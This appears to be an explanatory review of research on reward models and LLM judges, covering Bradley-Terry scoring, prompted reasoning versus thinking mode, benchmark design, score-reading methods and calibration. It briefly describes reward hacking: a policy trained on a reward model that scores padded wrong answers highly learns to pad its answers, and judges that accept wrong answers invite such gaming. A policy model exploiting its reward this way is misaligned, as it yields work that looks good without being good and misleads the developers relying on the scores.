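# Reasoning in reward models: prompting at inference time compared with training by reinforcement learning

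## What reward models do and how they come to reason

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use it mainly to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained (the policy) writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to filter training data.

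A standard reward model outputs a single number without explanation. Many newer ones are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can ask for that reasoning in the prompt, or use reinforcement learning to train the model until its reasoning leads to good verdicts. Both methods take far more computation than outputting a single number, so it matters how much the reasoning improves the verdicts and which method improves them more.

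### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 if they match. No program tests whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, complete and helpful, and stories are even harder to check.

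People can say which of two responses they prefer, so developers show an annotator a prompt and two responses and ask for a choice. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair, and reward models learn from many thousands of these pairs.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how such pairs were labeled in a dataset of 40,476 samples covering general chat, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators who accepted the responses as valid had to prefer one. The researchers then kept the three grades that agreed most, discarded the sample if these were too far apart, and rounded their average. Samples that averaged to zero after rounding stayed in the release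 but were not used to train reward models.

That filter removes many of the cases where people really disagree, and other datasets are noisier. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the accuracy ceiling for the test sets of some earlier RLHF projects at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagreed. A "correct" verdict on preference data therefore means that the judge agreed with the people who labelled it, whereas on a maths problem it means that the judge picked the right answer. Studies of reasoning judges use both kinds of label, and a method that helps with one may not help with the other.

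### From comparisons to a score

A scalar reward model is a language model with its last part swapped out. Where the original had machinery for predicting the next word, the reward model has a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, r. Training links these numbers to the preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

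P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives this by assuming that every item has a hidden positive strength p and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, gives the sigmoid. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probabilities, and a score of 4.5 is meaningful only relative to another score. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset, which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's.

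*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used an existing reward model to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which called the cat an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. If these are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the correct answer has a probability of sigmoid(0.01), or 50.2%, of beating the short wrong answer and sigmoid(−0.18), or about 45.5%, of beating the long one. The model scored a padded wrong answer above the correct one, and its output gives developers no explanation. A policy trained on such scores would learn to pad its answers, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

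### Models that write their verdict

A generative reward model keeps a language model's ability to predict words and uses it to judge responses. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define the task as reading a prompt and two responses, then writing a text, token by token, that names the preferred response. The aim is to maximise the chance that this choice matches the label. They argue that scalar models are opaque and that hard comparisons call for intermediate steps, which a single number cannot express. They also concede that the reasoning in earlier generative models was often too superficial to help.

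Any capable language model can judge responses without special training. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for this, written for the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare the two responses and explain briefly, ignore their order and length, and end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. Here, "judge" means any language model that gives its verdict on responses in text, whether or not it was trained to.

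Scoring a response with a scalar model takes about as much computation as generating one token, whereas a judge may generate hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative reward model needs more than 100 times as much computation per verdict. They consider this a serious obstacle to using one in RLHF, where the policy produces thousands of responses.

Scalar and generative models differ in their output, but reward models also differ in their input. A pointwise model rates one response at a time, while a pairwise model reads two together and picks one. Scalar models are nearly always pointwise, even though they are trained on pairs. Only the training loss uses the pair, and the model scores each response without seeing the other. Generative models can be either kind. RM-R1 compares two responses, while the generative model of Wang and colleagues writes a critique and turns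 it into a score.

A pairwise judge can directly compare two responses at the point where they differ, such as the single word in the Schrödinger example. But many judges favour the response in a particular position, so careful experimenters run every comparison twice with the order swapped. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ranking eight responses takes eight pointwise ratings, but 28 pairwise verdicts if every pair is compared. Pointwise ratings on a coarse scale can produce ties, such as when two responses both get a 7.

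### Four ways to reach a verdict

The experiments on reasoning judges compare four situations, though few of them include all four.

The judge may give a verdict without any reasoning. Every scalar model works this way, and so does a language model told only to name the better response. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) call such a language model their "vanilla" judge in *JudgeBench*.

*Prompted reasoning* changes the model's instructions but not its weights. The model is prompted to produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. With the MT-Bench prompt, the model writes a short explanation. With a more demanding prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, it writes its own answer to the question, then analyses both responses, then decides.

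In *thinking mode*, the judge is a model already trained to reason on other tasks, usually maths and code, where programs can check the answers. In the training cycle Lambert describes, the model attempts many questions several times each, training shifts its weights towards the correct attempts, and the process repeats over the same questions. A model trained this way writes a long chain of thought before it answers, sometimes thousands of tokens, including when it is asked to judge. Smaller models often learn to do this through distillation, which is supervised training on the output of a larger model that went through the cycle.

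Finally, a developer can use *reinforcement learning* to train the reward model to judge. The model reasons about a preference pair, gives a verdict, and receives a reward that depends on the verdict. In RM-R1, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not.

Thinking mode causes much confusion because it has features of both prompting and training. As with prompting, the person building the judge only changes a setting and doesn't train anything. But the model learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, unlike an ordinary model that reasons because an instruction tells it to. That training didn't reward the model for judging well. Skill at solving problems may carry over to judging solutions to them, but it is much less obvious that it carries over to judging a condolence letter.

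Studies often blur the distinction between thinking mode and related techniques such as prompted reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses "explicit reasoning" to mean thinking mode and compares it with prompting techniques, although the title could suggest support for asking judges to explain themselves. Tan and colleagues tested ordinary and "reasoning-enhanced" models with the same Arena-Hard prompt, so they compared prompted reasoning alone with prompted reasoning plus thinking mode. They did not compare a thinking model with an ordinary model that simply answers.

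Some reward models also combine a thinking mode with training on judging. Chen and colleagues built some RM-R1 models from ordinary instruction-following models and others from models that had already learned to reason through distillation. When one of the latter judges well, that is partly because it could already reason before it was trained to judge. Wang and colleagues failed to train a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and succeeded only after switching to a related reasoning model with 49 billion parameters. They still trained their scalar models from the 70-billion-parameter model. Their generative and scalar models therefore differ in starting model and size as well as in whether they reason.

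Comparing a judge's results with and without thinking doesn't always isolate the effect of thinking. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text, distinguishes two ways of making the comparison. InternVL3.5 lets the user switch thinking on or off in one set of weights, so nothing else changes. Qwen3-VL comes as separate Instruct and Thinking models. Comparing these is closer to the choice a buyer faces, but it doesn't show how much of a gap comes from thinking itself, because the two models also differ in their training.

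A good test of what training on judging adds would compare the same reasoning model before and after that training, with thinking of similar length both times. For prompting, the test would compare a single ordinary model with and without the instruction to reason.

### The benchmarks and what a guess would score

Six names recur in these experiments. Four of them test judges, one is a dataset and one tests policies.

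RewardBench consists of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in sections for chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response among four, which lowers the baseline for guessing to 25%. The 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously published, cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. The 25% baseline doesn't apply to a sixth part, Ties, whose questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring some right answers over others. Generative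 judges can either pick from the four responses or rate each one alone, and Malik and colleagues report whichever works better for each model.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and avoid being swayed by style. Each right and wrong answer has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the "normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the "hard" ones. Random guessing scores 50% on each type. A model that judges only by style also averages 50%, because it gets all the easy comparisons, half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones right, so the hard score is more informative than the average.

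JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, and exactly one is correct. The judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guesses at random each time therefore scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. The 50% random baseline that Tan and colleagues give holds only if a guessing judge picks the same response in both orders. Scalar models meet this condition because they score each response alone. A judge with some skill could score 40% if it often favours one position.

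HelpSteer3, the dataset of human preferences described earlier, was meant for training and has no official accuracy for random guessing. If an experimenter holds out part of it as a test set and excludes ties, random guessing is right half the time.

Arena-Hard instead measures how good a policy is. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. A language model judge, prompted to work out its own solution first, compares the policy's answer to each prompt with that of a fixed baseline model, with the two answers presented in both orders. The score is the policy's win rate, so a policy as good as the baseline would get 50%, as would any policy if the judge chose at random. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version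 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing. When researchers train a policy with a reasoning judge and then report its Arena-Hard score, they are using a second judge, with its own biases, to check the results of training with the first.

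## Prompting a judge to reason step by step

The standard judging prompts for MT-Bench and Arena-Hard both have the judge write something before its verdict. Early support for this came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It found that GPT-4 sometimes approved a wrong answer to an elementary maths problem it could solve on its own, because seeing the wrong answer misled it.

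In one test, GPT-4 compared two much weaker models' answers to ten maths questions. It judged each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers cut the failures to 6. Generating GPT-4's solution separately and adding it to the prompt as a reference answer cut them to 3.

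This is decent evidence that a judge should work out a maths problem before marking it, but weak evidence that reasoning helps in general. The default prompt already asked for a short explanation, so the judge wrote something before its verdict under both prompts. The improvement came from solving the problem instead of commenting on other models' solutions. The test also used only ten questions, none of which was a matter of taste.

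Testing whether reasoning helps a judge with preferences requires, for comparison, a judge that gives no explanation. It also requires choosing how to read the judge's score, and this choice matters a great deal.

### Two ways to read a score

Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including "6", "7" and "8". Most software takes the most likely token and throws the other probabilities away. This reading is the *mode*. The alternative is to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results, which gives the *mean*:

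mean = Σ s × P(s), summed over every score s on the scale

Suppose a judge rates two responses separately. For response A, it gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to an 8. For response B, it gives 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to a 6. The mode is 7 for both, so the judge appears to have no preference. But the means are 7.4 and 6.6, so A clearly wins. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that many different distributions share a mode, so taking the mode discards information that the mean can keep.

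Suppose the judge first writes an explanation for each response and describes both as solid but unremarkable. A score of 7 is then almost certain. If its probability rises to 1 for both responses, both mean scores are 7 and the judge no longer prefers A. If it rises only to 0.98, with the remaining 0.02 still on 8 for A and 6 for B, the means are 7.02 and 6.98. A is still ahead, but a single different adjective in either explanation could reverse the order.

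### What a short explanation did to four judges

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically to evaluate text. They tested these models on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and on 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons for which the human judges were unanimous. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie half a point.

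The researchers compared two nearly identical prompts, only one of which asked for a short explanation before the verdict. When the small models had to answer without explaining, the researchers began the reply for them with words such as "Rating A:", so that the verdict came next.

The researchers used the judges in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scored one response at a time from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it saw two responses and gave each a score from 1 to 9, and in pairwise ranking it only picked the better one. The researchers ran both pairwise formats with the responses in both orders and combined the results.

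With the mean reading, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of the 40 scoring cases, which cover four judges, two scoring formats and five test sets (counting each of RewardBench's four sections as a test set). In most ranking cases, they were more accurate with the explanation. The table shows overall RewardBench accuracy with the mean reading, first with an explanation and then without.

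| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 / 88.0 | 87.1 / 87.6 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 / 79.3 | 72.1 / 76.8 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 71.0 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 / 75.2 | 70.5 / 70.8 | 69.7 / 48.8 |

In pointwise scoring, the three small judges gained between 6.6 and 10.6 points when they gave no explanation. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, and on MT-Bench it did slightly better with an explanation. The evidence that reasoning harms scoring therefore comes mainly from models with seven or eight billion parameters.

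The benefit of removing the explanation also depended heavily on how the researchers read the scores. Across the four judges, removing it in pointwise scoring raised average RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. A developer who looked only at printed scores would have seen little benefit from the change.

The probabilities changed as expected from the worked example. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the standard deviation of each score distribution after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, it averaged 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without, or about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original nine-point scale. The spread was smaller with an explanation in every format they measured, for both GPT-4o and Llama.

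When Llama gave no explanation, its most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean was 69% accurate on those pairs. With an explanation, fewer pairs tied (27%), but the mean was only 60% accurate on them. On pairs that didn't tie, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate. Nearly all the advantage of the mean therefore comes from detecting slight preferences when the most likely scores tie, and an explanation leaves fewer of these preferences to detect.

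On the maths and code section of RewardBench, where a judge might be expected to need reasoning most, Llama's pointwise accuracy was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4 experiment from 2023. The most likely reason is that Zheng's team had the judge solve the problem, while the later prompt only asked it to explain its evaluation of a response. A small model can write a fluent explanation of a wrong solution without checking it, then score the solution to match. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test a judge that writes its own reference answer, which they list as a limitation.

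### Why small judges need reasoning to name a winner

The result reverses for small models in pairwise ranking. Without an explanation, scores on MT-Bench fell from 80.0% to 76.5% for Llama, from 73.5% to 65.5% for Mistral, and from 75.4% to 33.4% for Prometheus.

Writing an explanation gives a judge model more computation, because the model can use each word it has written to choose the next. It also commits the model to one line of argument, which narrows its probabilities for the final verdict. The format determines which effect matters more.

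Rating a single response from 1 to 9 is fairly easy to do in one step of computation, and the nine possible scores let the model show a slight preference. Writing an explanation first adds little and removes some of that preference. Choosing between two long responses is harder, because the model has to read both, compare them and give the result in one token. Wang, Zhang and Choi argue that this requires a more powerful judge. Small models do it badly in one step, so they gain more from the extra computation than they lose from the reduced spread in their judgments. GPT-4o can apparently do it without reasoning first, at least on RewardBench.

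Results from pairwise scoring support this account. The judge still receives both responses, but it writes a score for each, and those scores serve as a short intermediate step. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way without writing an explanation, which was better than when it wrote an explanation and named a winner. Pointwise scoring without an explanation did slightly better, at 81.6%. Someone who must use a small judge can therefore avoid the problem by asking for scores, which also takes much less compute than asking for reasons.

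The 33.4% is somewhat suspect. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Prometheus was choosing the worse response more often than not, and losing the benefit of reasoning doesn't explain that. The researchers report that the small models often failed to follow the required verdict format in ranking and had to be given a simpler one, so some of the drop may come from difficulty with the answer format. The smaller drops for Llama and Mistral are better evidence that ranking needs reasoning.

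Reading the judge's probabilities instead of its printed verdicts matters in ranking too. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. The printed verdicts contradict each other and count as a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. When Mistral was prompted to explain its judgments, it scored 51.5% on MT-Bench from its printed verdicts and 73.5% from the averaged probabilities. This 22-point gap is far larger than the 8 points it lost by not explaining.

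### Accuracy and confidence can move in opposite directions

Whether an explanation helps GPT-4o depends on seemingly minor details, such as the scoring scale. On a 99-point scale instead of a nine-point one, its pointwise accuracy was higher with an explanation than without one on both RewardBench (87.4% against 86.7%) and MT-Bench (84.8% against 82.9%). Llama was still more accurate without an explanation on both benchmarks. A short explanation probably makes little difference to a strong judge's accuracy.

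Reasoning step by step affects a judge's confidence more than its choice of winner. When GPT-4o judged pairs of responses on MT-Bench, explaining first raised its accuracy at picking the majority's favourite from 85.9% to 87.3%. Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared its probabilities with the share of human votes for each response, this time including the pairs on which people disagreed. Explaining first raised the mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.136, so the probabilities became a worse guide to how divided people were.

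Similar evidence comes from outside preference judging. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for small models on problems designed to trap them, a larger reasoning budget can raise confidence without a matching rise in correctness, though it presents this as an observed pattern and not a general law. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found the opposite in LLaVA-Critic-7B, a judge that reads images as well as text. Adding a reasoning step to the prompt improved the judge's correlations with the reference scores by 5 to 13% and cut the share of verdicts in which one score had a probability above 0.99 from 51.4% to 25.6%. Reasoning therefore doesn't always narrow the distribution, and developers who plan to use the probabilities should measure its effect with their own judge and prompt.

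Even without reasoning, a 0.9 from the judge can't be trusted to mean a 90% chance of being right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes judges' token probabilities as badly overconfident. The mean can still rank responses well, because ranking only requires the better response to get the higher number.

### Averaging over several chains

The narrowing has an obvious remedy. Wang, Zhang and Choi let each judge write one explanation, always choosing the most likely next word. But the same judge could have written many others, and some would have led to different scores. Looking at one explanation hides that variation. If S is the score and C is the chain of thought that precedes it, the total variance splits into two parts:

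Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C])

The uncertainty in a judge's score has two parts. The first is the uncertainty left after the judge finishes a chain of reasoning, averaged over the possible chains. The second is how much the expected score differs from one chain to another. The score probabilities after a single chain can only show the first part. To recover the second, the developer has to sample several chains and average their scores.

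In a version of the earlier example where every chain ends in a definite score, response A gets a 7 from 60% of chains and an 8 from the rest, while B gets a 7 from 60% and a 6 from the rest. With one sampled chain per response, the judge ties whenever both get a 7, which happens 36% of the time. If the judge averages five chains per response, it ties only if all ten scores are 7, which happens 0.6% of the time. In every other case A wins. With real judges, B will sometimes get the higher score by luck, but averaging still helps because luck affects an average less than a single score.

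Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on BiGGen-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, each with handwritten marking criteria. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing feedback, and the researchers measured how well its ratings correlated with human ratings. When GPT-4o wrote feedback first, the score from its single most likely output had a correlation of 0.635, and the average score from five samples had a correlation of 0.666. Averaging also beat taking the median or the most common of the five scores, which, like using the single most likely output, discard slight leanings towards other scores.

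Direct scores benefited equally, rising from 0.636 to 0.664, so writing feedback made almost no difference when the prompt contained both the criteria and a reference answer. Feedback did help when the researchers removed that information. Without the criteria, averaged scores reached 0.591 with feedback and 0.570 without it. With neither criteria nor a reference, they reached 0.487 with feedback and 0.422 without it. Feedback seems to partly make up for missing instructions, because the judge has to identify what matters before commenting on it.

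Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning in a single run disappears with averaging. Without the criteria, the single most likely output scored 0.571 with feedback and 0.507 without. Averaging five samples shrank the gap from 0.064 to 0.021. The average of five direct scores is a rough substitute for the mean computed from token probabilities, and it is available even when a model's provider hides those probabilities. Five direct scores also use only a handful of output tokens, whereas five chains of reasoning can use thousands.

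These results suggest that narrowing is not always harmful. Yamauchi and colleagues also measured how well the five sampled scores agreed with one another, using a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Without the criteria, writing feedback raised the coefficient from 0.818 to 0.909. The scores therefore varied less, but their agreement with people also improved. Narrowing does harm when it removes variation that reflected real differences between responses, but it helps when the scores varied because the judge lacked a consistent standard.

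The two studies' results for GPT-4o still conflict. Its pointwise accuracy on RewardBench was marginally better without an explanation, even though the prompt had no reference answer or detailed criteria, and Yamauchi's results suggest that reasoning should help in that case. The prompt did name qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, which may have been enough guidance. The studies also used different measures. Correlation with ratings of many separate responses depends on how consistently a judge uses the scale across tasks, while pairwise accuracy only requires the right order within each pair.

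*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) uses judges to grade solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10, averaging 64 verdicts per solution from two gpt-oss models. Changing the prompt shifted the scores but hardly altered the ranking of the solutions, with correlations above 0.9. Two Qwen3 judges in the same paper gave scores so close to 10 that they barely distinguished the solutions. Averaging more verdicts does little to help with such judges, because the extra scores are mostly 10s too. Repeated sampling also makes training more expensive. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* notes that the strongest judges sample long critiques many times, which makes them a large share of the cost of each reinforcement learning step.

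### Newer judges

GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B all date from 2024, and their "reasoning" was a brief explanation written in response to a single prompt. The closest later test is in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had 13 models compare every pair of answers, in both orders, for 650 questions with six answers each. The main prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict, and a second version asked for the verdict alone.

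The researchers measured the judge's consistency, not its agreement with people. One measure is how often a verdict changes when the answers swap places. The other is how many verdicts would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a ranking without loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent when the six answers came from models of very different ability. Results varied when all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were harder to tell apart. Qwen3-30B became 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. The first result fits the earlier finding that small judges need reasoning to name a winner, since these judges were also naming winners.

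Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the explanation and top models don't, but their scores make this hard to accept. With explanations, DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 46.7% of the difficult pairs and Qwen3-30B on 41.3%. The supposedly stronger judge was already less consistent, which may be why dropping the explanation hurt it less. The instruction to skip the explanation also means something different for DeepSeek-R1, another of the 13 models, because it was trained to reason before answering.

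Consistency is also an imperfect stand-in for accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both measures. Across the 13 models, inconsistency had a correlation of about 0.89 with errors on RewardBench 2, so better judges tend to be more consistent. But this doesn't show that a prompt that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

The evidence is even less direct for the models of 2026. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a minimal prompt and with a long one that added scoring principles, worked examples and a step-by-step procedure. The long prompt raised agreement with human raters from 0.910 to 0.941, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the judges rated how toxic a sentence was. It made practically no difference when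 they rated positive or negative sentiment.

The same judges also marked answers to difficult exam questions after being given the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5% and the prompt rarely affected it, but detailed prompts reduced the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. A judge that accepts wrong answers invites reward hacking when its verdicts are used as rewards. The long prompt changed several things at once, so the step-by-step procedure may have contributed little to the reduction.

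None of these later studies repeats the 2025 experiment on a newer ordinary model with human preference labels and the mean reading. Many newer judges work in thinking mode, so they reason step by step even without the instruction. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, thinking mode raised the accuracy of small Qwen3 judges by about 10 percentage points. Adding worked examples to the prompt of a non-thinking judge brought only modest gains and used more than eight times the computation.

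## When to switch on a reasoning model's thinking mode

The ten-point gain in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* came from an unusually clean comparison. The researchers ran the same Qwen3 weights on the same prompt with thinking mode switched on and off. They tested models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and showed each one every RewardBench pair in both orders.

The gain suggests that skill at solving problems carries over to judging, but very unevenly. The table shows accuracy without thinking, then with it.

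| Judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning (maths and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

With thinking mode on, every judge gained about 20 points on maths and code, but the two smaller judges gained almost nothing on safety. Maths, code and harder chat accounted for nearly nine tenths of the 4B judge's total improvement. The 0.6B judge stayed below 50% on harder chat and safety even with thinking, so it was probably too weak for those comparisons however long it reasoned.

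Thinking also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On 16.6% of the maths and code pairs, the 4B judge was right only with thinking, and on 1.7% it was right only without it. On ordinary chat pairs the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking changed few verdicts, and about 40% of those changes were for the worse.

### Whether a better prompt can replace thinking

The researchers also tried to improve the non-thinking judges by adding material to the prompt. For the 4B judge, seven worked examples raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, a rubric by 4.9, and a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.2. Thinking raised it by 10.5 points. Thinking multiplied the computation by only 1.8, far less than the examples, which the judge had to read before every verdict.

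Safety was the exception. With a rubric, the 4B judge reached 95.3% there, against 87.7% with thinking. The 1.7B judge reached 84.5%, against 71.7%. The researchers argue that safety verdicts depend on a policy, so a judge needs to know the rules more than it needs time to think. That is plausible, and the seven examples beat thinking on safety at all three sizes too. (The 0.6B judge got worse with the rubric.)

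But the rubrics included information a judge wouldn't have in practice. The researchers wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench, and the one for dangerous requests begins by stating that refusal is the correct behaviour. Someone judging ordinary traffic doesn't know in advance which requests belong in that subset. The study also reports no results for a thinking judge with a rubric, an obvious combination to test.

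### Resistance to irrelevant cues

The researchers tested whether irrelevant cues changed the 4B judge's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 items. They swapped the order of the responses, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attached names such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", or had another model pad the rejected answer. Across six such tests, the judge's verdicts were consistent an average of 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without.

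Much of this seems to come from the gain in accuracy. When the order of the responses changed, thinking raised consistency on maths and code from 76.4% to 96.4% but left it at 95.3% on ordinary chat. A judge that has worked out the right answer has less reason to rely on position. Padding remained the most effective distraction, with consistency at only 83.5% even with thinking. In harder chat, attaching a name to a response reduced consistency slightly more with thinking than without.

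### A less favourable result on other benchmarks

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It used RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, always with two responses per comparison. Thinking raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B judge and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B judge. The 4B judge's gain of 4.5 points was less than half the same model's gain in the earlier study.

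The gains came mostly in maths and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little and sometimes fell. Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations, based on reading individual cases.

Thinking helps when the judge has to verify something. In one example, the judge compared two responses to a question that required finding how many times 7 divides the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. One response missed the extra factor, but the non-thinking judge chose it because its explanation was more detailed. The thinking judge did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other response.

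Thinking mode adds nothing when the correct answer is obvious. In one example, a judge compared two explanations of why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. It picked iron oxide both with thinking mode on and with it off.

Thinking mode can make a judge less accurate when it brings in irrelevant considerations. On one medical multiple-choice question, the non-thinking judge picked the right response. The thinking judge went through the options one by one, wrongly concluded that the question was about testing vibration with a tuning fork, and picked the wrong response.

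A simpler explanation for the last case may be that the judge lacked the necessary medical knowledge. Long reasoning can uncover an arithmetic error because the text contains everything needed to find it. It can't supply a medical fact that the model never learned, and it gives the model more chances to arrive at a false one. The non-thinking judge's reasoning was also weak, since it chose the right response largely because that response was more detailed. These examples were hand-picked, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how often each explanation applies.

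### How far the two studies disagree

Most of the difference between the averages probably comes from the mix of test items. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports results on four RewardBench sections, and maths and code make up a quarter of its average. In the other study, half of the JudgeBench pairs are knowledge questions and only about 10% of RewardBench 2 is maths. The average gain is smaller on a benchmark where thinking helps with a smaller share of the items, even if the judge's gain on each kind of item is the same across benchmarks.

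Thinking improved the 4B judge's score on harder chat by 18.7 points, almost as much as on maths and code, which is evidence against the claim that thinking is mainly for maths and code. Many of the harder chat pairs include a misleading response, such as an eloquent one that answers a slightly different question from the one asked. Spotting the problem requires checking each response against the instruction, which is also verification. Zhang and colleagues put these pairs in one large chat category with much easier ones, which would dilute such a gain. Whether a task involves something to check is therefore a better guide to when to use thinking than whether it is maths.

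Both studies measure the advantage of long, trained reasoning over a brief explanation, so neither shows what thinking adds to a judge that answers immediately. Zhang and colleagues told the non-thinking judge to write a short explanation first, and the computing estimates in the other study imply that its non-thinking judge also wrote far more than a one-word verdict. The previous section showed that a brief explanation can itself reduce accuracy in some formats. Both studies also count only verdicts, so they don't show whether thinking narrows the spread of a judge's scores, as short explanations often do.

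### Extra thinking in stronger judges

Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a frontier model may not need the same help. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,019 records of AI agents operating computers and phones. Human annotators had marked each run as a success or a failure. The judge read the agent's log of thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots, then gave its own verdict.

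More thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest judge in the comparison, and by 0.9 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.6 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.4, or about four verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that thinking compensates for the limits of weak models but does little for the best ones.

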